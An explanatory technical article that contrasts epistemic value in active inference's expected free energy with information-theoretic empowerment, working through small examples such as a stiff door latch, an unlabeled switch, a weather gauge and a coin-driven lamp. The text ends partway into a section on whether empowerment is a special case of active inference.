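# Epistemic value in expected free energy and empowerment: learning about the world and influence over it

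## What each quantity measures and how it is computed

Epistemic value and empowerment are quantities from information theory that can guide an agent's behavior when it has been given no reward to pursue. Epistemic value is the information that an agent expects to gain by carrying out a plan. It is part of active inference, a theory from neuroscience, associated above all with Karl Friston, that treats perception and action as one process of inference. Empowerment is the most information that an agent's actions could carry into its future. It came out of research on adaptive systems at the University of Hertfordshire in 2005. Researchers count both among the models of intrinsic motivation, a term from psychology for doing something for its own sake.

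Epistemic value and empowerment are both mutual informations measured in bits, which has encouraged claims that they are the same thing. They differ in which variables the information connects and in whether the calculation includes a maximization over the agent's actions.

### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

The *entropy* of a variable X is the average uncertainty about its value before one looks:

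$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and an event that is certain has none. The *conditional entropy* H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, once one knows X. The difference between the two is the *mutual information*, and it comes out the same in either direction:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X) = H(X) - H(X|Y)$$

An agent at a door with a stiff latch can push or wait. Pushing opens the door half the time, and waiting leaves it shut. If the agent pushes on half of all occasions, the door opens on a quarter of them, and the entropy of the outcome is 0.811 bits. Knowing the action reduces this uncertainty to an average of 0.5 bits, because one bit remains after a push and none after waiting. The mutual information between action and outcome is therefore 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits.

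This figure depends on how often the agent pushes. If it always pushed, the mutual information would be zero, since there would be no choice left to find out about. The best frequency turns out to be two pushes in five: the door then opens one time in five, the entropy of the outcome is 0.722 bits, the average remaining uncertainty is 0.4 bits, and the mutual information rises to 0.322 bits. No other frequency gives more. That maximum is the *channel capacity*,

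$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y),$$

which Claude Shannon introduced as the highest rate at which a sender can transmit reliably over a noisy line. Mutual information depends on the sender's habits as well as on the line. Capacity depends only on the line, here the table that gives the chances of open and shut for each action.

### Expected free energy in two forms

In active inference, an agent carries out a sequence of actions A, the world ends up in a state S that the agent cannot observe directly, and the agent receives an observation O that depends on S. The agent's model of this process contains parameters Θ, such as the probability that a push opens the door. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (de Vries, Nuijten and colleagues, 2025) defines the model as a product of four factors: how observations arise from states and parameters, how states follow from actions,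 what the agent believes about the parameters, and which actions are available to it. A *policy* is one particular action sequence a, which the agent evaluates as a whole. Below, q denotes the agent's predictions under that policy.

Preferences enter as a probability distribution p\*(O) that gives high probability to the observations the agent wants. Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues (2016), in *Active inference and learning*, identify the logarithm of this distribution with utility. The *expected free energy* of a policy is then

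$$G(a) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q(O|a)}[\log_2 p^*(O)] \;-\; I(S;O\,|\,a),$$

and the agent picks policies for which G is low. The term on the left is small when the policy leads to observations that the agent prefers. The mutual information on the right is the epistemic value, and because of the minus sign an agent that minimizes G seeks it out.

The literature often writes the same quantity as risk plus ambiguity. Two lines connect the forms. Replace the mutual information by H(O|a) − H(O|S,a), then collect the terms that concern observations alone:

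$$G(a) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q(O|a)}[\log_2 p^*(O)] - H(O|a) + H(O|S,a)$$

$$\phantom{G(a)} = D_{KL}\big[q(O|a)\,\|\,p^*(O)\big] + H(O|S,a)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ is the average logarithm of the ratio between two distributions, and it is zero only when they are the same. Here it measures the *risk*, the gap between the observations the agent predicts and those it prefers. The conditional entropy is the *ambiguity*, the uncertainty about the observation that would remain if the agent knew the state. The verbal summary in Friston and colleagues puts a minus sign before the ambiguity, but the algebra gives a plus sign.

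A closed box is equally likely to hold a coin or be empty, and an agent can shake it once or leave it alone. A box with a coin in it rattles half the time when shaken, and an empty box never does. These probabilities are the same as in the door example, with the coin in place of the push, so shaking has an epistemic value of 0.311 bits. If the agent likes rattles and silence equally, the preference term is 1 bit whatever happens, and G = 1 − 0.311 = 0.689 bits. Written as risk plus ambiguity, G = 0.189 + 0.5, which is also 0.689 bits. Leaving the box alone brings certain silence and no information, so its G is 1 bit. The agent shakes the box because shaking has the lower G.

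Minimizing ambiguity alone would have favored the opposite choice, since certain silence has an ambiguity of zero and shaking has an ambiguity of half a bit. Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018) point out in *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* that one text equates expected free energy with the ambiguity term alone. Low ambiguity means that each state produces a predictable observation, but different states may still produce the same one. Epistemic value also depends on the entropy of the observations, which the risk-plus-ambiguity form includes in the risk. The clean way to isolate epistemic value is therefore to make the preferences flat. With N possible observations, all equally welcome, G becomes log₂ N − I(S;O), and the agent only gathers information about the state. De Vries and colleagues describe this special case, which statisticians call Bayesian experimental design,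 as what remains after removing the risk term. Read literally, with the state as the only unknown, that would leave the ambiguity.

Some authors define preferences over states instead of observations, so the risk is the divergence between predicted and preferred states. De Vries and colleagues treat this as a distinct cost function, whereas Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, call the two versions mathematically equivalent. Both can be right, depending on what is assumed. If the preferred observations are the ones that the preferred states would produce, the state version exceeds the observation version by the average divergence between what the agent would actually conclude about the state from an observation and what it would conclude if its preferences were facts. Millidge and colleagues assume that these conclusions coincide, which makes the two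 versions equal, but in general the versions differ.

Epistemic value enters G with a weight of exactly 1, which some authors regard as an advantage over exploration bonuses that engineers tune by hand. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026) makes this argument for decision problems in which observations reduce the agent's reward and come before it commits to a choice. In these problems, the information gain I(S;O) is the entropy of the current belief minus the average entropy of the belief after the observation. The weight that earned the most reward was 1 in two of five small test problems and 0.5 in the other three, so the fixed weight is a reasonable default more than an optimum. The argument also assumes that preferences and information share a unit. Cooper and Velasquez use raw rewards in place of log probabilities, so doubling all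 the rewards and observation costs would halve the relative weight of information even though its coefficient would still be 1.

### Learning where one is and learning how things work

The coin in the box is a hidden state. An agent can also be uncertain about the parameters that govern how the world works, and active inference has a separate term for this. Suppose the agent thinks the door's latch is equally likely to be stiff, so that a push opens the door half the time, or jammed, so that a push never does. By the same arithmetic, one push gives I(Θ;O) = 0.311 bits of information about the parameter, and waiting gives none.

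The name for this here is *parameter information gain*, as opposed to the *state information gain* I(S;O). Other names in the literature are novelty and, with the sign reversed, ignorance. The 2015 formulation of expected free energy had no such term. In their reconstruction of it Biehl and colleagues show why it needed none: the agent's model of the dynamics and of the sensors was simply the true one, which left only states to infer. Later versions added the term in approximate form, and Biehl and colleagues supply the exact Bayesian expression, which in the present notation reads

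$$I(\Theta;O\,|\,a) = \sum_o q(o|a)\int q(\theta|o,a)\,\log_2\frac{q(\theta|o,a)}{q(\theta)}\,d\theta .$$

To evaluate this quantity, the agent works out how each observation the policy might bring would change its beliefs about the parameters, and measures each change as a divergence. It then averages the divergences, weighting each by the probability of the observation. Biehl and colleagues note that the expression is identical to the objective of knowledge-seeking agents, which other researchers had proposed independently of active inference. Exact evaluation takes a lot of computation because the number of terms in the sum over possible past states grows exponentially with time. Working implementations therefore use variational approximations, which replace the exact beliefs with simpler distributions fitted to them.

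When states and parameters are both unknown, a single observation can bear on both, and one has to be careful about adding up. The total is

$$I(S,\Theta;O) = I(S;O) + I(\Theta;O|S),$$

where the last term is what the observation would add about the parameters if the state were already known. The novelty term in the formula of de Vries and colleagues has this conditional form, so it adds to the state information gain without error. The unconditional I(Θ;O) of Biehl and colleagues is the right answer to a different question, namely how much the agent will learn about the parameters given that it may remain unsure of the state. The two agree when the agent observes the state directly and starts out certain of where its actions lead, or when only the parameters are in doubt.

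Researchers dispute whether any of these epistemic terms follows from the basic principle of active inference, the minimization of *variational free energy*, a measure of how badly the agent's beliefs fit its model and its data. Millidge and colleagues extended that measure to future observations in what they regard as the most natural way and obtained a quantity that discourages exploration. Expected free energy equals their quantity minus the information gain. De Vries and colleagues responded with a proof that minimizing ordinary variational free energy does yield expected free energy, plus a penalty for complexity, if the agent's model includes a prior for its preferences and three further "epistemic" priors. However, they built the epistemic priors from the entropies and divergences that the result requires. One, for instance, favors policies in proportion to the exponential of the entropy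 of future states. The theorem therefore shows that the information-seeking term is compatible with variational inference, but does not derive the term from premises that don't already contain it.

### Empowerment

Owning a corkscrew seems better than not owning one, even with no bottle in sight. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a survey chapter, open with this example, and it conveys the idea well: some situations leave an agent prepared for more than others do. The original paper, by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), starts from a handful of specific goods, such as sugar around a bacterium, social rank among chimpanzees and money in the bank, and looks for what they have in common. The answer it proposes is potential influence. Counting available actions would be a crude measure of that, because several actions may have the same effect and one action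 may have several. Klyubin and colleagues therefore treat the agent's actions as the input of a communication channel and its later sensor reading as the output. The agent's empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;O)$$

Here A is a sequence of n actions and O is the observation that follows it. The probabilities p(o|a) must describe what happens when the agent freely sets its actions, not what tends to accompany those actions in a record of past behavior. Otherwise, mutual information, which is symmetric, would register a mere correlation. Klyubin and colleagues note that capacity assumes complete control over the input, which makes it a causal notion.

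In a world without noise, each action sequence leads to one outcome, and empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach. An agent on an open grid that can step in four directions or stay put can reach five squares in one move, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. At the end of a narrow corridor, it can only stay or step back, so its empowerment is one bit. In two moves on the open grid, it has 25 action sequences, but many end on the same square. It can reach only 13 different squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits.

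Maximizing over p(a) makes the score depend on the situation rather than on the agent's habits. Without the maximization, the result would be the *action information* for a given distribution of actions, and a lazy agent in front of the stiff door would look powerless. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) calls the maximizing distribution a device for scoring a state, as opposed to a model of what the person in that state will do. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, likewise explain that an empowerment-driven artificial agent does not draw its actions from the distribution that achieves the capacity.

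In reinforcement learning, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) distinguish *potential* empowerment, the capacity, from *effective* empowerment, the mutual information achieved by a particular set of learned behaviors, in *The Geometry of Empowerment*. They observe that popular methods for learning skills directly maximize only effective empowerment, though some of the methods' authors speak of empowerment.

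### Finding the maximum

When outcomes are noisy, there is usually no formula for the maximum. The standard way to compute it is an iterative procedure that Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published separately in 1972.

1. Start with any distribution over the actions that gives each a positive probability, for example equal shares.
2. Compute how likely each outcome is overall, p(o) = Σ p(a) p(o|a).
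3. For each action compute $d_a = \sum_o p(o|a)\log_2 [p(o|a)/p(o)]$. This number is large when the action's effects stand out from the average of all actions.
4. Multiply the probability of each action by 2 to the power $d_a$ and rescale so that the probabilities again sum to one.
5. Return to step 2 and repeat. The current estimate of empowerment is the average of the $d_a$, weighted by the probabilities of the actions. Stop when it no longer changes by more than some small threshold.

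For the door with the stiff latch the rounds look like this:

| Round | Probability of pushing | d for pushing | d for waiting | Estimate in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.208 | 0.415 | 0.311 |
| 1 | 0.464 | 0.244 | 0.381 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 0.441 | 0.271 | 0.359 | 0.320 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

At the start, waiting has the more distinctive effect because it never leaves the door open, so the process shifts probability toward it. As waiting becomes more probable, its effect becomes less distinctive. The process settles when both actions are equally distinctive, and the value they then share is the capacity. The condition in step 1 is needed because, as Salge and colleagues warn, an action that starts with probability zero can never gain any.

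Empowerment can be calculated exactly only over short horizons because the number of action sequences grows exponentially. With five actions and n steps, there are 5ⁿ sequences, each with its own row of probabilities. For continuous variables, researchers use approximations or special cases such as linear systems with Gaussian noise.

Most of this work assumes *open-loop* action sequences, which the agent fixes in advance and carries out regardless of what it observes. In a *closed-loop* version, later actions can respond to what happens along the way. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* uses a closed-loop version and measures influence over the whole trajectory, so the maximum is the number of steps times the logarithm of the number of actions. Salge and colleagues expected little difference between open and closed loops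 in most settings, though they cite an example in which feedback increased empowerment.

### Whose outcome, and whose probabilities?

Papers differ on two choices in the definition of empowerment. One is which outcome to measure. Klyubin and colleagues chose the agent's own sensor, reasoning that even if a neurosurgeon notices that you can make a certain neuron fire, you'll never know you have this control if you never perceive any consequence of it. *Action-to-observation empowerment* excludes such influence, while *action-to-state empowerment* includes it. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) uses observations, and Ji and colleagues use future states. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) falls between the two, with a "sensor" that selects the components of the state the agent cares to control. Since actions affect observations only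 through the state, the observation version can never exceed the state version. For example, an agent with poor eyesight may have far more influence than its empowerment over observations indicates.

The other choice is which probabilities p(o|a) to use. *Objective empowerment* uses the true probabilities, and *subjective empowerment* uses those in the agent's model. For example, a crane might have a lever that moves it left or right, with wiring that someone reverses at random each morning. The lever gives perfect control whichever way it is wired, so objective empowerment is one bit. An operator who doesn't know the current wiring has to average over both cases. In her model, each lever position is equally likely to move the crane left or right, so her subjective empowerment is zero.

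According to Salge and colleagues, an agent with no information about the state of the world computes an empowerment no higher than the average it would compute if it could tell some situations apart. That average is in turn no higher than the average for an agent that knows the state exactly. Knowledge can therefore raise subjective empowerment, which is the main connection between empowerment and epistemic value. The rule holds when the agent's beliefs average correctly over the true possibilities. An operator who wrongly believes that a cut cable is intact will credit herself with a bit of control that she doesn't have.

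### Scoring a plan and scoring a situation

I(S;O|a) and I(Θ;O|a) measure how much carrying out a given policy will reveal about something the agent does not know. The prior probabilities of that unknown are fixed by the agent's current beliefs. Shaking the box would yield 0.322 bits if the agent gave the coin a probability of two in five, but an agent cannot adopt a belief in order to learn more from the next observation. In empowerment, the source of the information is the agent's own choice of action, whose probabilities it can vary, so it makes sense to maximize over them. The agent already knows what it did, and the information flows from its action to the world.

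The two quantities also respond differently to repetition. Once the door has opened, the agent knows that the latch is stiff and not jammed, so further pushes have a parameter information gain of zero. The objective empowerment of standing in front of the door with the latch engaged is 0.322 bits both before and after that discovery. Salge and colleagues say that empowerment is not designed to drive exploration, and that an agent with high empowerment is doing well by this measure even if it knows little about its surroundings.

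A score for situations does not yet tell an agent what to do. Klyubin and colleagues mention two ways to act on it, going where empowerment is high or changing one's own sensors and actuators, and their 2005 experiments concern the evolution of sensors and actuators. For an agent that moves about, Biehl and colleagues give an explicit rule that splits the future in two. The agent first considers some near-term actions, a-now, and scores them by the empowerment that it would have afterwards:

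$$\mathfrak{E}(a_{\text{now}}) = \max_{p(a_{\text{later}})} I(A_{\text{later}};\,O_{\text{end}}\,|\,a_{\text{now}})$$

The maximum is over the later actions only, and these are hypothetical. The agent executes the near-term actions with the highest score, then recalculates from wherever it ends up, so it may never use the options it has gained. Ji and colleagues illustrate this with a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. A policy that maximizes potential empowerment goes to the top, where every route down is open, and stays there. Effective empowerment instead rewards walking down the various routes.

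Under this rule, the agent fixes the distribution of its later actions without regard to what it will observe before taking them, so an observation does not by itself raise the score. If the crane operator's near-term action is to read the wiring diagram, the score is still zero, because the rule averages over both wirings before it takes the maximum. If she instead computed her empowerment separately for each wiring the diagram might show, then averaged the results, the score would be one bit. The state information gain from reading the diagram is one bit in either case.

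## Four small worlds: two switches, a weather gauge and a random lamp

The differences between epistemic value and empowerment are easiest to see in worlds small enough that we can calculate every number by hand. In each of the four worlds, the agent acts once and then makes one observation. The figures come from the definitions, not from experiments.

### A switch with known wiring

A switch turns a lamp on when it is up and off when it is down, and the agent knows this. The action A is the position the agent chooses, the state S is whether the lamp is lit, and the observation O is what the agent sees, which always matches S.

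Under the policy "up", the agent is already sure that the lamp will be on, so seeing it lit removes no uncertainty about the lamp or the wiring. Both kinds of information gain are therefore zero, and the same is true for "down". Empowerment is 1 bit, because two actions lead to two outcomes that the agent can tell apart. Subjective and objective empowerment are equal because the agent's beliefs are correct. Empowerment is also the same whether it is calculated over states or observations, because the agent sees the lamp directly.

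### The same switch without labels

Now suppose the agent doesn't know which switch position turns the lamp on, and considers the two possible wirings equally likely. The wiring is the unknown parameter Θ. Whatever the agent does, it expects the lamp to be on with probability one half, so seeing the lamp gives it 1 bit about the state. Seeing the lamp also reveals the wiring, because if the switch is up and the lamp is lit, then up means on. The parameter information gain is therefore also 1 bit.

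Adding the two would give 2 bits, which is impossible, since an observation with two possible values has an entropy of at most 1 bit. Once the agent has chosen a position, the lamp and the wiring are in effect a single unknown, because knowing either is enough to work out the other. The rule for joint gains counts the bit once:

$$I(S,\Theta;O\,|\,a) = I(S;O\,|\,a) + I(\Theta;O\,|\,S,a) = 1 + 0 = 1 \text{ bit}$$

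Some published formulas make it easy to overcount information gain here. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) writes expected free energy with one information gain for hidden states and another for parameters, where the second compares the agent's initial beliefs about Θ with its beliefs once it knows both the state and the observation. With exact probabilities, each term is 1 bit for the unlabeled switch, so the total is 2 bits. The formula treats the predicted state and the parameters as independent, so the total is too high by the dependence it leaves out, I(S;Θ|a), which is 1 bit here. *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (2020) starts from the joint gain, which is correct, and approximates only when it splits this gain into a state term and a parameter term.

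As with the crane with unknown wiring, empowerment is 1 bit objectively and zero subjectively. The subjective value is zero because, averaged over the two wirings, either switch position lights the lamp with probability ½. In the original empowerment paper, Klyubin and colleagues (2005) treat actions with the same effect on the sensor as one "logical" action, so the agent, given its beliefs, has only one logical action with this switch.

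The subjective and objective figures differ in when the averaging happens. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) explains that context-free empowerment averages the channel over the states of the world and then takes its capacity, whereas context-dependent empowerment takes the capacity in each state and then averages the results. With the wiring as the context, context-free empowerment is zero and context-dependent empowerment is ½ · 1 + ½ · 1 = 1 bit. Context-dependent empowerment can never be lower than context-free empowerment because, as Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) point out in *Keep Your Options Open*, an agent that observes the context can always ignore it.

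The agent arguably doesn't control the lamp yet. Klyubin and colleagues interpret empowerment in a known context as the capacity of a channel whose sender and receiver both have the side information, and this agent doesn't have it. If someone asked it to turn the lamp on, it would succeed half the time. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, reserve the term "true empowerment" for what an agent can actually do, rather than what is possible in principle or what the agent believes, but they don't define it operationally. For this switch, true empowerment would presumably be zero on the first try and 1 bit after that.

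A single trial turns the unlabeled switch into the labeled one. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) defines empowerment for a physical state paired with a belief, which makes this change easy to express. The switch scores zero when paired with an even belief about the wiring and 1 bit when paired with a settled belief. Each pair is scored separately, so the uncertain agent gets no credit for being one trial away from the higher score.

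### A gauge that shows the weather

An agent indoors can look at a weather gauge or leave it alone. Rain and sun are equally likely, and the gauge is reliable. Here S is the weather, and O is "rain", "sun" or, if the agent doesn't look, a blank.

Looking at the gauge has a state information gain of 1 bit, and not looking has none. The agent knows how the gauge works, so it has no parameters to learn. The agent's influence over the weather is zero because the chance of rain is one half whether it looks or not. *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment* (2019) defines empowerment in this action-to-state form.

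Action-to-observation empowerment is 1 bit. If the agent looks half the time, it sees a blank with probability ½ and each reading with probability ¼, so the observation has 1.5 bits of entropy. Knowing the action reduces this to 0.5 bits on average, so the mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum for two actions. The agent fully controls whether it sees a reading, but it can't affect the weather.

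Empowerment over observations never exceeds empowerment over states if actions affect observations only through the state. This condition fails when the weather is the whole state, because looking affects the observation directly. If the state also includes the direction of the agent's gaze, the condition is met, and action-to-state empowerment also becomes 1 bit.

Empowerment also depends on what the agent observes when it doesn't look. Suppose this is identical to what it observes when it looks and the gauge reads "sun". Looking then gives "rain" half the time and not looking never does, the same probabilities as for the door with the stiff latch. Empowerment drops to 0.322 bits, but looking still gives 1 bit of information about the weather.

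Wilson and colleagues found the same effect in pymdp, a software library for active inference. In its standard version of their maze task, the agent observes its position (four values), a reward signal (three) and a contextual cue (two), which gives 24 combinations. Because the agent observes where it is, each action leads to a different set of observations, and empowerment is at its maximum before the agent has learned anything. They point out that the number of observations in each set doesn't matter as long as the sets don't overlap. The same is true of the gauge. Looking can produce two readings and not looking produces only one, but the capacity is the same as for a lamp with two states.

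Whether this is a flaw depends on what one wants to measure. Klyubin and colleagues (2005) considered turning a page with the left hand or the right. The two actions have the same result if only the visible page counts, but different results if the feeling of the moving hand counts. They count whatever the agent perceives, so 1 bit is the correct score for the gauge by their definition. Wilson and colleagues instead propose computing both empowerment and information gain only over the kinds of observation the agent has preferences about. For an agent that wants to stay dry and doesn't care about gauges, this reduces empowerment to zero, as one might wish. But if the agent plans only one step ahead, it also removes the epistemic value of looking, because an agent indoors stays dry whether it looks or not. Looking would regain its value only if the agent planned far enough ahead to include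 going out with or without an umbrella.

### A lamp that follows a coin

In the last world, the switch isn't connected to the lamp. A fair coin toss decides whether the lamp lights, and the agent knows this. The state information gain is 1 bit, because the agent can't predict the toss but can see the result. The parameter information gain is zero, and so is every form of empowerment.

Before its first trial, the agent with the unlabeled switch makes the same predictions as the agent with the random lamp. Each expects the lamp to be on or off with equal probability, whatever it does. State information gain and subjective empowerment are therefore the same in both worlds, and only parameter information gain distinguishes them in advance. After one trial, the agent has nothing more to learn about the unlabeled switch, but the random lamp still yields a new bit of information about the state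 on every trial. This is why agents that value state information can be drawn to randomness.

If the agent did not know the coin's bias and considered every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely, 0.279 of the first toss's one bit would be about the bias, and the other 0.721 would be about the toss alone. The share about the bias would shrink toward zero as the agent learned the bias.

The 1-bit figure also depends on treating the lamp as a hidden state. A modeler could instead treat the coin mechanism as always being in the same state, which produces "on" or "off" at random. The same bit would then be ambiguity, and the information gain about the state would be zero. Wilson and colleagues model their maze this way. Entering either arm leads to a single hidden state that yields cheese or a shock with equal probability, so they assign the move no information gain. The agent's experience and its empowerment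 over observations are the same under both descriptions, but the epistemic value about the state depends on which one the modeler chose.

### The results side by side

All figures are in bits. The information gains are for the more informative action, where there is one.

| World | State information gain | Parameter information gain | Joint gain | Empowerment over states | Empowerment over observations |
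|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, known wiring | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unlabeled switch, first trial | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 subjective, 1 objective | 0 subjective, 1 objective |
| Unlabeled switch, afterwards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Weather gauge | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lamp that follows a coin | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An agent choosing which world to enter would decide differently under each measure. If it maximized state information gain, it would find the unlabeled switch, the gauge and the coin equally attractive. With parameter information gain, it would prefer the unlabeled switch to the other three. With subjective empowerment over states, it would prefer the labeled switch, and with subjective empowerment over observations, the labeled switch and the gauge would tie for first.

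Biehl and colleagues write the intrinsic part of active inference as the parameter information gain minus the ambiguity. The unlabeled switch then scores 1 bit, and the coin lamp scores zero because the agent sees the lamp clearly. The gauge also scores zero whether or not the agent looks, because the reading is certain given the weather and the blank it sees otherwise is always certain. An agent with this objective would have no reason to check the weather.

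### One sum for influence and learning

All these figures are calculated from the same few entropies, and one equation relates them. Deriving it requires only the definition of mutual information as a difference of entropies, which Salge and colleagues list among their standard identities. The rest of the derivation is worked out here, not taken from the papers on empowerment or active inference.

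Consider everything that might bear on the observation: the action, the parameters and the state. Together they carry

$$I(A,\Theta,S;O) = H(O) - H(O|A,\Theta,S)$$

bits of information about it. Now subtract and add H(O|A), then do the same with H(O|A,Θ):

$$\begin{aligned} I(A,\Theta,S;O) ={}& [H(O)-H(O|A)] + [H(O|A)-H(O|A,\Theta)] \\ &+ [H(O|A,\Theta)-H(O|A,\Theta,S)] \end{aligned}$$

Each bracket is a mutual information, so

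$$I(A,\Theta,S;O) = I(A;O) + I(\Theta;O|A) + I(S;O|A,\Theta).$$

This follows from the chain rule for mutual information and holds for any fixed distribution over actions. I(A;O) is the action information, and its maximum over those distributions is subjective empowerment over observations, provided that the agent's choice of action doesn't depend on anything it doesn't know. I(Θ;O|A) is the parameter information gain, averaged over the actions. I(S;O|A,Θ) is the state information gain that would be left for an agent that already knew the parameters. Influence and the two kinds of learning therefore add up to the total without overlap. If the agent takes its two actions equally often, the parts are as follows.

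| World | Influence | Learning about parameters | Learning about the state | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, known wiring | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unlabeled switch, first trial | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unlabeled switch, afterwards | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Weather gauge | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Lamp that follows a coin | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The gauge offers only half a bit of learning because the agent looks at it only half the time. For the unlabeled switch, learning and influence add up to 1 bit both before and after the first trial, but learning becomes influence once the agent knows the wiring. The sum stays the same because the position and the wiring together always determine the lamp, which is equally likely to be on or off as long as the agent keeps using both positions equally.

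The change can also be gradual. Suppose a faded label leads the agent to believe with probability r that up means on, and let h(r) be the entropy of that belief in bits. The agent then has h(r) bits left to learn about the wiring, and its subjective empowerment over the lamp is 1 − h(r) bits. Any drop in its uncertainty about the wiring therefore raises its empowerment by the same amount. With r = 0.9, the agent has 0.469 bits left to learn and 0.531 bits of empowerment.

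One could also split off the wiring before the action, which gives I(Θ;O) + I(A;O|Θ) + I(S;O|A,Θ). The total is the same, but for the first trial of the unlabeled switch the parts are now 0 + 1 + 0. The 1 is influence given the wiring, which is the objective empowerment calculated earlier. The lamp alone reveals neither the position of the switch nor the wiring, but someone who knows either one can infer the other from the lamp. The bit is therefore information about the position and wiring jointly, and it counts as learning for an agent that knows its action and as influence for an observer who knows the wiring.

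What an agent learns does not always increase its influence. If the weather stays the same after the agent has looked at the gauge, the amount left to learn falls from half a bit to zero, but the agent's influence over the observation is still 1 bit. Salge and colleagues define an optimal context as the least an agent has to know about the world for its empowerment to reach the average of an agent that knows everything. For the switch, this context is the wiring, which takes 1 bit to specify. For the gauge, it is empty, because the weather doesn't affect what the agent can achieve by looking or not looking.

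The zero for the first trial also depends on there being only one step. With two steps, an agent that fixes both positions in advance still can't choose whether the lamp is lit at the end, but it can choose whether the lamp changes, because moving the switch always changes it. Subjective empowerment is therefore 1 bit if the outcome is the whole sequence of observations. If the second action can depend on the first result, the agent can also choose the final state by trying one position and moving the switch if the lamp isn't in the state it wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* notes that capacity with feedback over a whole trajectory is always at least as large as open-loop capacity to the endpoint. For the unlabeled switch, the first is 1 bit and the second is zero.

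### Why the maxima fall in different places

The learning terms are averages over actions, so an agent maximizing them should take the most informative action every time. But action information is zero whenever one action is certain, as the door showed. It is a concave function of the action probabilities and is usually highest when the agent mixes actions.

The gauge shows the effect in numbers. Let the agent look with a given frequency and compute both parts.

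| Frequency of looking | Influence over the observation | Learning about the weather | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2/3 | 0.918 | 0.667 | 1.585 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Influence is greatest when the agent looks half the time, and learning is greatest when it always looks. Their sum peaks in between, at log₂ 3, where the two readings and the blank are equally likely. An agent that maximized the sum would therefore maximize neither influence nor learning. In practice the conflict is milder than the table suggests, because the agent never has to follow the mixture of actions used to score its situation.

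The entropy of the observation also limits the sum of learning and influence. A lamp that is either on or off provides at most 1 bit, so a full bit of learning leaves no room for influence. A richer observation has room for both. If a labeled switch controls one lamp and a coin determines another, the agent has 1 bit of influence and gains 1 bit about the state from a single glance. The chain rule doesn't require learning and influence to trade off or to rise together.

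### When the agent sees the whole state

Three of the four worlds have a lamp in plain view, so that O = S. No uncertainty about the state remains after the observation, and the state information gain simplifies to

$$I(S;O\,|\,a) = H(S|a) - H(S|O,a) = H(S|a).$$

Averaged over actions, this is H(S|A), the uncertainty about the state that remains when the action is known. Empowerment is now the maximum of H(S) − H(S|A), so it subtracts the same quantity that state information gain rewards.

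The door with the stiff latch falls between the labeled switch and the coin. If the agent knows how the latch behaves and pushes two times in five, its state information gain averages 0.4 bits, which is the amount empowerment subtracts from the entropy of the door. An agent seeking only state information would push every time, since each push gives a full bit, and its action information would be zero.

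With O = S, the chain rule also divides H(S|A) into two parts:

$$H(S|A) = I(\Theta;S|A) + H(S|A,\Theta)$$

The two terms on the right are the uncertainty from not knowing how the world works and the randomness that would remain even if the agent knew. H(S|A) consists entirely of the first for the unlabeled switch and entirely of the second for the coin lamp. State information gain rewards both terms equally and subjective empowerment subtracts both equally, while parameter information gain rewards only what the agent can learn about the wiring.

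Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, describes empowerment as maximizing the variety of observations (the H(O) term) while keeping them controllable (the −H(O|A) term), and notes that hidden states can replace observations. He also points out that the ambiguity term of expected free energy is zero under full observation. Only risk remains, and with flat preferences over on and off it equals 1 − H(S|a). Expected free energy is then 1 bit for the labeled switch and zero for the coin lamp, so the agent chooses the coin lamp.

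The sign of this term also matters in the maximum occupancy principle, another account of intrinsic motivation, in which an agent seeks variety in its actions and in the states that follow. Its reward is a weighted sum of the entropy of the actions and the entropy of the next state given the action. Kiefer notes that a negative weight on the state entropy gives an approximation to empowerment. With weights of 1 and −1, the reward for a single step is H(A) − H(S|A). When the actions are equally frequent, this is 1 bit for the labeled switch and zero for the unlabeled switch and the coin lamp, matching subjective empowerment. But a disconnected switch beside a lamp that never lights also scores 1 bit, although its empowerment is zero. The mismatch arises because the approximation uses H(A) where empowerment uses H(S), so a choice of switch positions raises the score even when every position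 leaves the lamp dark.

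## The claim that empowerment is a special case of active inference

In the small worlds above, epistemic value and empowerment rarely agree. Yet *Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020) states that empowerment is a special case of active inference when all policies are equally risky. The paper is mostly about agents that plan by predicting how their own beliefs will change, and the claim appears in an appendix that presents several older theories as active inference with some part left out. Kiefer cites the claim and argues for a similar conclusion, starting instead from empowerment.

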